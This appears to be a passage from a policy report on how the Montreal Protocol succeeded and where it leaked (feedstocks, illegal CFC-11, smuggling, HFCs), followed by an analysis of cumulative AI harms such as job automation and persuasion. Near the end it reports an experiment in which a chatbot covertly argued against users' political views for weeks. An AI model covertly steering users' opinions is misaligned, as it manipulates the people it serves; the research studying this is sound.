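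Lundberg and colleagues asked whether countries with more trade at stake ratified sooner. For each year, they counted the regional trade agreements each country belonged to and the clauses in those agreements that required members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol. They found 44 agreements with at least one such clause. The table shows how much higher a country's chance of ratifying in a given year was with each additional agreement or clause. Each range covers the results of two statistical models.

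| Amendment | One more trade agreement | One more ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

All the estimates are in the same direction, though some of the ranges are very wide. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments hurried to avoid losing the gains from their trade deals. One of their models accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography or legal tradition, but it cannot rule out that a government opening up to the world signs trade deals and environmental treaties at about the same time. The study also leaves out the original 1987 treaty, because most countries had joined it before the first ozone clauses appeared in 1994.

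The same study found that trade deals could increase the use of the chemicals. It followed countries for three years before and after they signed each of 265 agreements. After signing an agreement without an ozone clause, the average country's CFC consumption moved about 980 ODP-tonnes closer to its limit but stayed below it. Agreements with a clause more than reversed that effect. For CFCs and halons, being able to enforce the clause through the agreement's dispute procedure made no clear difference. Most countries were comfortably within their limits, so their trade partners rarely had anything to enforce.

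*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2015. It counts 28 kinds of provision that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it, and compares them with the number of countries that later joined and the number of later amendments. After accounting for each agreement's length and age, each extra restriction was associated with about 15 per cent more countries joining later and 23 per cent more amendments. Provisions that encourage trade had no clear relationship with either.

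The study offers two explanations. Companies in countries outside a treaty may press their governments to join so that they can regain access to markets. Companies in member countries may also come to profit from the rules, as some CFC producers did. These producers first lobbied against the Protocol, but after developing substitutes they wanted tighter limits, which would expand the market for the substitutes.

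These explanations are plausible, but the study compares different treaties and does not observe what happens when one treaty gains or loses a trade ban. Negotiators may put trade restrictions into treaties that were likely to grow anyway, and there is some sign of this in the results. Controlling for the total population of the founding members cuts the estimated effect of trade restrictions on accessions by almost half and leaves it only marginally significant. Agreements with a funding mechanism, technical assistance or easier terms for developing countries also attracted more members. Having a compliance or enforcement mechanism made no measurable difference.

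The Kigali Amendment on HFCs is another reason to be cautious about how much the trade bans achieve by themselves. Most parties have ratified it, yet its ban on HFC trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033. Governments may be ratifying early because they know the ban is coming. But Article 5 countries also have a more immediate incentive, because ratifying makes them eligible for money to replace HFCs.

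On balance, the evidence suggests that trade restrictions help a treaty gain members. It does not show how many countries the restrictions brought into the Montreal Protocol, or whether they would have been enough without the payments.

### Extra time and money for developing countries

Article 5 status, which carries the easier terms, now applies to 147 of the 198 parties, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea. Because their deadlines were later, companies elsewhere had time to develop the substitutes and make the early mistakes, and many factory owners in Article 5 countries could wait until their equipment wore out before replacing it.

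Countries given a delay still needed money for new production lines, so the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, with a first budget of $240 million for 1991 to 1993. Countries without Article 5 status pay for it. Their shares follow the scale used for the United Nations budget, and no country pays more than 22 per cent (TEAP, 2026). They can pay in cash or promissory notes, or by carrying out projects themselves.

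The Fund covers *incremental costs*, the extra costs of giving up a controlled chemical. If a refrigerator factory switches to another gas, these costs can include new equipment, patents, royalties and training, but not the factory's ordinary running costs. Other grants pay to train repair technicians and customs officers, or to recover and recycle old refrigerant. When a plant that makes HFCs closes, the Fund can pay for lost profits, dismantling the plant and compensating displaced workers, according to the Multilateral Fund (2025).

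The size of a payment depends partly on how much chemical a company gives up. For HFCs, a large maker of household refrigerators can receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of its yearly use, and a large foam maker up to $9. A large refrigerator maker that uses 100 tonnes a year could get at most about $1.4 million. Smaller companies in some industries get higher rates. Countries that use only small amounts of HFCs, and only to service equipment, get a fixed sum between $135,000 and $360,000 to meet their first reduction target, with a bonus if they promise to go further.

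Offering to pay companies to stop producing HFCs can encourage them to start, so the Fund pays nothing for production capacity added after 1 January 2020, or 2024 for the countries with the later schedule. TEAP also deducts 15 per cent from its estimates for manufacturing, because the foreign-owned share of a factory does not qualify for support.

Because the list of controlled chemicals has grown, the Fund has paid to convert some factories more than once. A company that replaced CFCs with HCFCs, and then HCFCs with HFCs, now has to replace the HFCs too. The Fund will support that conversion even if it paid for an earlier one. This was probably hard to avoid, because otherwise a company that had followed the advice given under the treaty would have been worse off than one that had waited.

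An Executive Committee of seven Article 5 countries and seven other countries runs the Fund. In 2025 the first group included China, Cuba and Togo, and the second included the United States, Japan and Sweden. The Fund pays out most of its money under multi-year agreements. A country commits to a series of reductions and receives the money in instalments, and it has to report how it used each instalment before it gets the next.

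The Fund and the trade bans also give the parties some leverage over members that break their limits. The parties usually respond first by helping with data, technology or funding, and then by issuing a formal caution. As a last resort, they can suspend a country, which could then lose its financial help or its right to trade in the chemicals with other members. Lundberg and colleagues report that, as of 2022, the parties had never suspended a country.

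By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, and countries had completed 87 per cent of them. The total has since reached $4.5 billion across 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That is an average of about $125 million a year since 1991, which is very little for a programme that helped replace a group of industrial chemicals across most of the world.

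The Fund has recently had trouble spending its money. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, or about $320 million a year, and $429 million of it was left over from earlier years. Yet in 2025 the committee approved only $138 million, for 286 projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wants faster cuts, criticized the underspending as a series of missed opportunities.

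The parties settled the next budget in Kigali in November 2026. TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, made up of $335 million carried over and $360 million in new contributions, the smallest new contributions for any three-year period since the first. The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as adequate. If TEAP is right, it will cover at most a little more than half the costs, just as Article 5 countries have to finish phasing out HCFCs and make their first cuts in HFCs.

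## Why was a short list enough for ozone, and where did it leak?

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A list of chemicals could achieve this because of five conditions:

- The listed chemical did the damage itself, whoever released it.
- A few companies made nearly all of it.
- Users could replace it, or chemists could develop something that would.
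- The leading countries expected to gain far more than they spent.
- Scientists could measure both the chemicals in the air and the ozone.

Several of the treaty's leaks opened where one of these conditions did not hold.

### What made CFCs suitable for a list

A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whether it escapes from a hospital refrigerator or a can of hairspray. It lasts about a hundred years in the air, so winds spread it around the planet and it hardly matters which country released it. Regulators therefore did not have to ask what people used the gas for or how carefully they used it.

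In the mid-1980s, only five companies made CFCs in the United States. The largest, DuPont, had about half of the American market and a quarter of the world's. But even a small plant can make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, using a process that dates from the 1930s.

Some users needed little help from chemists to give up the controlled chemicals. In 1987, many electronics companies thought nothing could replace CFC-113 for cleaning newly soldered circuit boards. But in January 1988, AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a solvent made from citrus fruit. Other companies changed how they soldered so that the boards needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, spent about $1 million on giving up CFC-113 and saved about $4 million. Refrigeration was harder, because a new refrigerant had to be safe to breathe, work with the machine's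 lubricants and last for years inside a sealed system.

Measurement was well advanced by the time of the treaty. Scientists had measured ozone from the ground since the 1920s, and James Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic in 1971, at a few dozen parts per trillion. In August and September 1987, a NASA aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. This was the best evidence yet that CFCs had caused the hole, but NASA announced it two weeks after diplomats signed the treaty in Montreal.

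### Montreal compared with Kyoto

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a much less successful treaty in which industrial countries promised to limit their greenhouse gases. The United States led the negotiations on ozone but never ratified Kyoto. Sunstein's explanation is that the American government expected to gain enormously from the Montreal Protocol and to lose from Kyoto. The table gives the estimates he cites for the United States alone, in billions of dollars.

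| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto | 12 | 325 | −313 |

By these figures, cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost, even if no other country followed. The country that mattered most therefore had little temptation to leave the work to others. A treaty was still worth having, because other countries' cuts made the American benefit 2.6 times as large at no extra American cost.

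Both sets of figures are open to challenge. Most of the estimated Montreal benefit is the value of avoiding more than five million skin cancer deaths through 2165. The Kyoto figures come from an economic model built around 2000, and many later estimates of climate damage are much higher. But even if the Montreal benefits were only a twentieth of the estimate, they would still be eight times the costs. Sunstein's argument also depends more on what governments believed at the time than on whether they were right.

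The comparison suggests that a good list and a clever schedule would not have saved Kyoto. It covered gases that come from almost every part of the economy, and the United States, its largest potential member, expected to lose from joining. In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries.

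### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1975, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. It then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was insufficient. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, CFC producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. The threat of regulation faded after Ronald Reagan's election that year, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

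The Alliance changed its position in September 1986, a year before the treaty, and accepted an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont supported a global limit soon afterwards, but neither wanted a phase-out. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an expert panel led by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

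CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to give them up. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) argues that regulation also suited DuPont's commercial strategy. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin profits, and a ban would force customers to buy newer chemicals that few companies could make. DuPont also had reason to fear an American law that left its European competitors alone, and an international treaty would restrict them too.

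In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the negotiations, Edward Parson rejects the popular claim that DuPont backed the treaty because it already had substitutes ready. The timing supports Parson's view, since DuPont was still arguing against deep cuts in March 1988, which a company with finished substitutes to sell would have had little reason to do. Commercial interest probably explains why DuPont moved so fast once a phase-out looked likely, but it does less to explain why a phase-out became likely.

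### Was ozone an easy problem?

Sunstein's figures support the view that ozone was an unusually easy case. A country that gains 65 times its costs by acting alone needs little persuading. Few companies were involved, and they could survive without the product.

Controlling CFCs looked difficult in 1986. American industry estimated that $135 billion of equipment in the United States relied on them. The European Community, whose members included several large producers, resisted deep cuts. Donald Hodel, the American interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead.

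In 1986, chemists already knew of HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. But nobody had paid for the years of toxicity tests, or for a factory, because no customer would buy an expensive refrigerant while CFC-12 was cheap. DuPont said that year that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulation or prices gave companies a reason to develop them, and the treaty gave them one. Refrigerator makers had no alternative to buy in 1986 partly because the treaty's rules did not yet exist.

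Both views are therefore partly right. The small number of producers and the huge benefits existed before the treaty, and negotiators can't create them for another problem. The treaty was partly responsible for the substitutes, but its rules mostly brought to market things that chemists already had within reach. Where chemists had nothing close, decades of pressure have sometimes failed to produce a substitute. Aircraft still carry halon-1301 to put out fires because nothing else works well enough, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Industrial countries stopped producing halons for such uses at the start of 1994.

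### How air samples revealed illegal CFC-11

National reports cannot reveal a factory that its government does not know about or does not want to mention. Measurements of the air can, because researchers can estimate the world's emissions of a long-lived gas without asking anyone who makes it. They need to know how much of the gas is in the atmosphere, how fast that amount is changing, and how many years an average molecule survives:

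emissions = yearly change in the amount + (amount ÷ lifetime)

Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 55 years, figures that are roughly right for CFC-11. About 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have released the other 60,000. If the yearly fall slows to 20,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to about 80,000. A mistake about the lifetime would shift both estimates by nearly the same amount, so scientists can be surer that emissions suddenly rose than of their exact level.

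Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The slowdown implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain such an abrupt rise. The pattern of readings at different stations pointed to new production, probably in eastern Asia.

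Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019). They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 readings jump when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. They combined the readings with models of the wind to estimate where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

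Eighteen Chinese foam makers in ten provinces confirmed to the Environmental Investigation Agency that they used CFC-11 (*Blowing It*, 2018). They used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which the treaty was also phasing out. The limit on HCFC-141b had made an older and more harmful chemical more attractive, and small plants could supply CFC-11 because it is simple to make.

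China stepped up its inspections after the findings became public. By 2019, global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen by about a quarter from their recent level, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase. Publicity was apparently enough to bring emissions down without any trade penalty. However, the foam made in those years still holds much of its CFC-11 and will release it for decades.

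Geography also helped with the detection, since two good stations happened to be downwind of the source. No one has fully located the rest of the increase, partly because much of the world has no station nearby. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate the stations.

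### Leaks from feedstock and by-products

Megan Lickley, who led a study of the ozone layer's delayed recovery, concludes in the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* that cheating has played only a minor role in the delay. Much of the gas that has delayed recovery came from production that the treaty permits.

The biggest continuing source is feedstock, chemicals that factories turn into something else and countries leave out of their production totals. Leaving it out looked harmless in the 1990s, when the parties' expert panel, TEAP, estimated that well-run plants let about 0.5 per cent escape and expected the total to decline. Carbon tetrachloride was then mainly a feedstock for CFCs, which were being phased out.

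Neither expectation held, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. The use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and the usual leakage rate is now about 3.6 per cent. If we ignore the differences between chemicals, 2.63 times the use and 7.2 times the official leakage rate would make emissions about 19 times what someone in 2000 would have predicted from steady use and the official rate.

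Carbon tetrachloride shows how the error came to light. Countries phased out its other uses in 2010, yet air measurements implied that tens of thousands of tonnes a year were still escaping. The assumed 0.5 per cent leakage, by-product emissions from making PVC plastic, and seepage from landfills and other old sites together explained far less than that. Researchers eventually raised their estimate of the leakage rate to 4.3 per cent, with about 2 points from making the chemical and 2.3 from using it. For every 100,000 tonnes produced, this raises estimated emissions from 500 tonnes to 4,300.

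Two methods support the estimate of 3.6 per cent for the other feedstocks. Comparing air measurements with reported production gives 2 to 4 per cent. Adding up losses along the supply chain gives 3.6 per cent, with 2.5 in production, 0.5 in distribution and 0.6 in conversion to the final product. For halon-1301, TEAP has discussed a rate of 26 per cent, but Reimann and colleagues don't consider it well established.

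By-products escape too. Factories that make the refrigerant HFC-125 unintentionally produce some CFC-115, for example, which they could separate and destroy.

For three possible futures, Reimann and colleagues projected when chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere, weighted by their effect on ozone, would return to their 1980 level. All three start from 2024 emissions of 90 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent, including emissions from old equipment and other remaining sources.

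| Feedstock leakage from 2024 | Emissions in 2050 | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates, mostly 3.6% | 63 | 2073 |
| 0.5%, as originally assumed | 30 | 2066 |
| None | 15 | 2065 |

The exemption causes a delay of eight years at the actual leakage rate, compared with one year at the rate the negotiators had in mind. The first date could slip further. If feedstock production kept growing until 2050 as it has over the past decade, the delay relative to the 0.5 per cent case would be well over ten years instead of seven. A 26 per cent leakage rate for halon-1301 would add another four years.

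Susan Solomon, a co-author who helped to link CFCs to the ozone hole in the 1980s, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*. Feedstocks fail the first condition on the list. A tonne of CFC in a spray can will reach the air whatever anyone does, but the damage from a tonne of feedstock depends on how well a factory maintains its valves and pipes. To control these leaks, governments would have to inspect plants or set leakage standards, which listing chemicals had otherwise let them avoid. The parties have urged each other to minimize these emissions since 1990, but in November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks.

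### Old equipment

The Protocol limits new supply and does not require anyone to give up a refrigerator or tear out insulation. This made the Protocol much easier to accept, but it left a *bank*, the stock of chemicals already in equipment, foam and storage. If a foam loses 2 per cent of its remaining gas each year, half the gas is still inside after 34 years. At that rate, foam made before a production ban in 1996 would still be leaking well into the second half of this century.

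Banks have also turned out to be larger than experts had assumed. In an earlier study, *Quantifying Contributions of Chlorofluorocarbon Banks to Emissions and Impacts on the Ozone Layer and Climate* (2020), Lickley and colleagues estimated that emissions from the CFC banks that existed in 2020 could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by about six years and would warm the climate as much as nine billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

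Governments could reduce this by collecting the gas and destroying it, but that means dealing with the many scattered owners whom the treaty otherwise bypasses. Recovering refrigerant from a scrapped refrigerator takes a technician, a cylinder and somewhere to send it. Getting the gas out of the walls of a demolished building is harder still. The Ozone Secretariat says the Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 developing countries inventory their banks and plan how to collect and dispose of unwanted chemicals. This work comes late for CFCs, because much of the gas has already escaped.

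### Smuggling

Smuggling grew out of the treaty's staggered deadlines. After 1996, Article 5 countries could still legally make CFC-12, but it was illegal to import new CFC-12 into the United States, where millions of cars still needed it. Russia missed its deadline and kept producing CFCs until 2000. American taxes had already widened the price gap. By 1995, the federal tax on CFC-12 was $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder. Customs officials in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among the port's contraband. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled or declared it in transit to Latin America.

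A customs officer cannot tell new CFC-12 from recycled CFC-12 by testing it, because the molecules are identical. Air samples do little to help either, because if the exporting country stays within its production limit, smuggling moves the gas between countries without adding to the world total. This kind of smuggling therefore did less harm to the ozone layer than the secret production in China, though it hurt the companies that had invested in substitutes.

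The trade has since shifted to newer chemicals. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated in *Doors Wide Open* (2019) that imports of HFCs into the European Union exceeded the legal quota by about 16 per cent in 2018.

### Methyl bromide

Industrial countries had to phase out methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers inject into soil to kill pests and weeds, by 2005. The treaty allowed exemptions for "critical" uses where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, so growers could argue that an alternative that worked was too expensive. For 2005, the first year with a normal limit of zero, the parties let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 baseline, much of it on strawberries and tomatoes. American strawberry growers received exemptions until 2016.

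Article 5 countries followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their phase-out date was 2015, but China obtained exemptions for growing ginger from 2015 to 2018, according to *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks*, a study of the air in the city of Mianyang. The study found methyl bromide there well above the global background, possibly because of past soil fumigation, rapeseed fields, or the burning of crops and wood. Because methyl bromide has so many other sources, measuring it in the air is a weaker check on what farmers report.

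The exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation has no end date. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston (2026), in *Exceptional use*, found from California's pesticide records that methyl bromide was used in 36 of the state's 58 counties between 2016 and 2022. This use persists partly because an importing country may require an exporter to fumigate, and the exporter cannot switch to another method until that country's plant-health authority agrees.

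Methyl bromide was harder to phase out than CFCs. The growers who used it were numerous and politically influential, and no single substitute worked for every crop and soil. Its use still fell steeply, but this took twenty years and involved much more argument about individual users.

### Substitutes that warmed the climate

The Protocol weighted chemicals by how much they deplete ozone. HFCs warm the climate but do not deplete ozone, so nothing in the original list discouraged companies from switching to them.

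HFCs were at first an improvement even for the climate, because CFCs are very strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a causes about an eighth as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12. HFCs became a problem as their use grew, with hundreds of millions of people buying air conditioners. The Ozone Secretariat reports that without controls, HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 4.26 billion. It expects the Kigali Amendment to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

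Measurements disagree with the official figures here too. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas about 15,000 times as strong as carbon dioxide, and the amendment requires countries to destroy as much of it as practicable. *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions* (2020), by Kieran Stanley and colleagues, compared reported cuts with air samples. The reports implied that emissions had dropped to about 2,400 tonnes in 2017, but the samples showed that they had reached 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest ever. The parties were still discussing the gap in November 2026, when they encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

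Many companies are replacing HFCs with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly and warm the climate very little. But manufacturers make some of the main HFOs from carbon tetrachloride, which depletes ozone when it leaks. Reimann and colleagues expect this use to increase carbon tetrachloride production by about 4 per cent a year until 2034. At present leakage rates, a treaty amendment that protects the climate is therefore slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

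Some ozone-depleting chemicals have never been on the list. World emissions of dichloromethane, a solvent, rose from 637,000 tonnes in 2006 to 1,171,000 in 2017, according to estimates cited in *Temporal Evolution, Source Apportionment, and Health Risks of Atmospheric Halocarbons*. Dichloromethane lasts less than six months in the air, so experts long assumed little would reach the stratosphere. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, and much of it comes from fertilized soil. In July 2026, Lesotho proposed asking the treaty's scientists for more information about nitrous oxide, but withdrew the proposal right after presenting it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates thought the gas was outside the Protocol's scope. No small group of factories controls how much nitrous oxide a field gives off, and farmers have no drop-in replacement for nitrogen.

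### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Despite the leaks, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole since peaking around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. At most, the air over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to the weather, because the ring of winds around the South Pole was unusually large and gave ozone-destroying reactions more cold air to occur in. The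 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and could have been one or two million larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Reimann and colleagues expect chlorine and bromine to stay above their 1980 level until 2073 at latitudes where ozone could recover by 2040. Ozone outside the polar regions should recover sooner than chlorine levels fall back, partly because carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

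Scientists have steadily pushed back the date by which they expect the chemicals to return to their 1980 level, from 2049 in the 2006 forecast to 2066 in the 2022 forecast. The University of Maryland attributes part of that 17-year delay to better knowledge, including new estimates of how long the chemicals last. The rest is due to unexpected emissions from old equipment, feedstock and undocumented production.

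The assessment's 2026 edition updates these estimates, so the 2022 dates may already need revising. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). NOAA's scientists said in November 2026 the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

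## Which AI harms build up from many small uses?

Every kilogram of CFC that escaped damaged the ozone layer, however innocent the reason for buying it. A treaty that limits an AI input for everyone makes most sense for harms that also come from ordinary use. Bostrom's definition of a type-2b vulnerability suggests four tests for finding them:

- Many actors take part, so the harm would continue if a few of them stopped.
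- They have ordinary reasons, such as saving time or money.
- Each act does little damage.
- The damage adds up, or pushes something past a threshold.

The last test is the hardest to apply. CFC emissions add up because the gases stay in the air for decades. Other small effects can cancel out, as when rival parties' advertisements pull voters in opposite directions. Some effects saturate, so each further act does less, and others go unnoticed until their total crosses a threshold.

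The table applies the tests to some common worries about AI. It ignores Bostrom's further requirement that the total damage be devastating.

| Possible harm | Many actors with ordinary reasons? | Little damage per act? | What happens as the acts multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replacing workers | Yes | Yes | Adds up if displaced workers are slow to find new income |
| Machine-made text and images | Yes | Yes | Adds up or saturates, depending on how much human work remains |
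| Persuasion | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly fades, and rival messages may cancel |
| Loss of skills | Yes | Yes | Adds up, though practice may reverse it |
| Reliance on the same few models | Yes | Yes | Little happens until a shared model fails |
| Cyberattacks and fraud | No | Not always | Adds up |

### Why cyberattacks and fraud fit poorly

Fraudsters usually have an ordinary motive, money, but most people who want money don't steal it. AI may let criminals attempt far more scams, and the losses add up, but the harm still comes from a minority who are willing to hurt someone. Cyberattacks can also fail the third test, because a single attack on a power grid could do enormous damage.

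If a random person used half as much AI, that would almost certainly not prevent a fraud. Police, banks and AI companies can prevent more fraud by looking for the offenders.

Carelessness about security is closer to type-2b. A company that puts off fixing a flaw in its software saves a little effort and makes everyone it deals with slightly less safe.

### Jobs

When a firm replaces staff with AI, it saves their wages. The former staff then have less to spend, and other firms lose most of those sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem.

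Suppose ten identical firms pay workers $100 per task, and AI can do the task for $30. Workers spend half their income on what the ten firms sell. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost income from new work or benefits. Automating a task saves a firm $70 but reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $35 (100 × 0.7 × 0.5). The firm that automates bears only a tenth of that loss, or $3.50.

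In the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last. A firm deciding alone keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it $66.50 per task (70 − 3.50). If the ten firms decided together, they would stop at $35 (70 − 35). Deciding separately, they automate 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined profits, even if every firm foresees the result. The excess grows with the number of competitors, and a monopolist would have none. Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess. In this example the tax would be $31.50, the part of the damage that falls on the other nine firms.

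The model passes all four tests, but it passes the fourth because of the assumption that displaced workers don't soon recover all their income. If they did, no demand would disappear. The simplest version also holds wages fixed and has owners who spend nothing on their firms' products, but the excess remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions. Their work shows how a trap could arise but doesn't establish whether firms are in one.

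The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired and names AI as a possible cause, but the employment figures don't establish the cause.

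The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon estimates a shortfall twice as large for a group of mostly white-collar industries. Levanon assumes they would have kept growing at 1.9 per cent a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. By rough arithmetic, assuming 1.5 per cent growth would reduce that gap to about 2 million jobs, and 1 per cent to about 700,000. The timing does not settle whether AI is the cause, because white-collar employment began to fall a few months after the release of ChatGPT, but also after a sharp rise in interest rates and the end of a hiring boom.

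Comparing people who are more and less exposed to AI is more informative, because a general slowdown should affect both groups. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

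In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, measured the exposure of 321 occupations to AI using records of what people ask the chatbot Claude to do. In the most exposed occupations, they found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. Both results could be right if employers are mainly hiring fewer beginners, who are a small part of any occupation. But the wage effect was largest among service workers and absent among top earners, which does not fit well with an explanation based on white-collar jobs.

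AI is probably making it harder for some graduates to start a career. How much of the missing 1.5 million it explains is unknown.

### Persuasion

AI is very good at changing people's minds when they agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses, moved them by about 8 points.

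The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

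In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Most people don't ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics, however. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in something closer to normal use. They built their own chatbot service and had American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

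- For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- A second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The covert effect is too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95 per cent range of −1.6 to 3.7 points.

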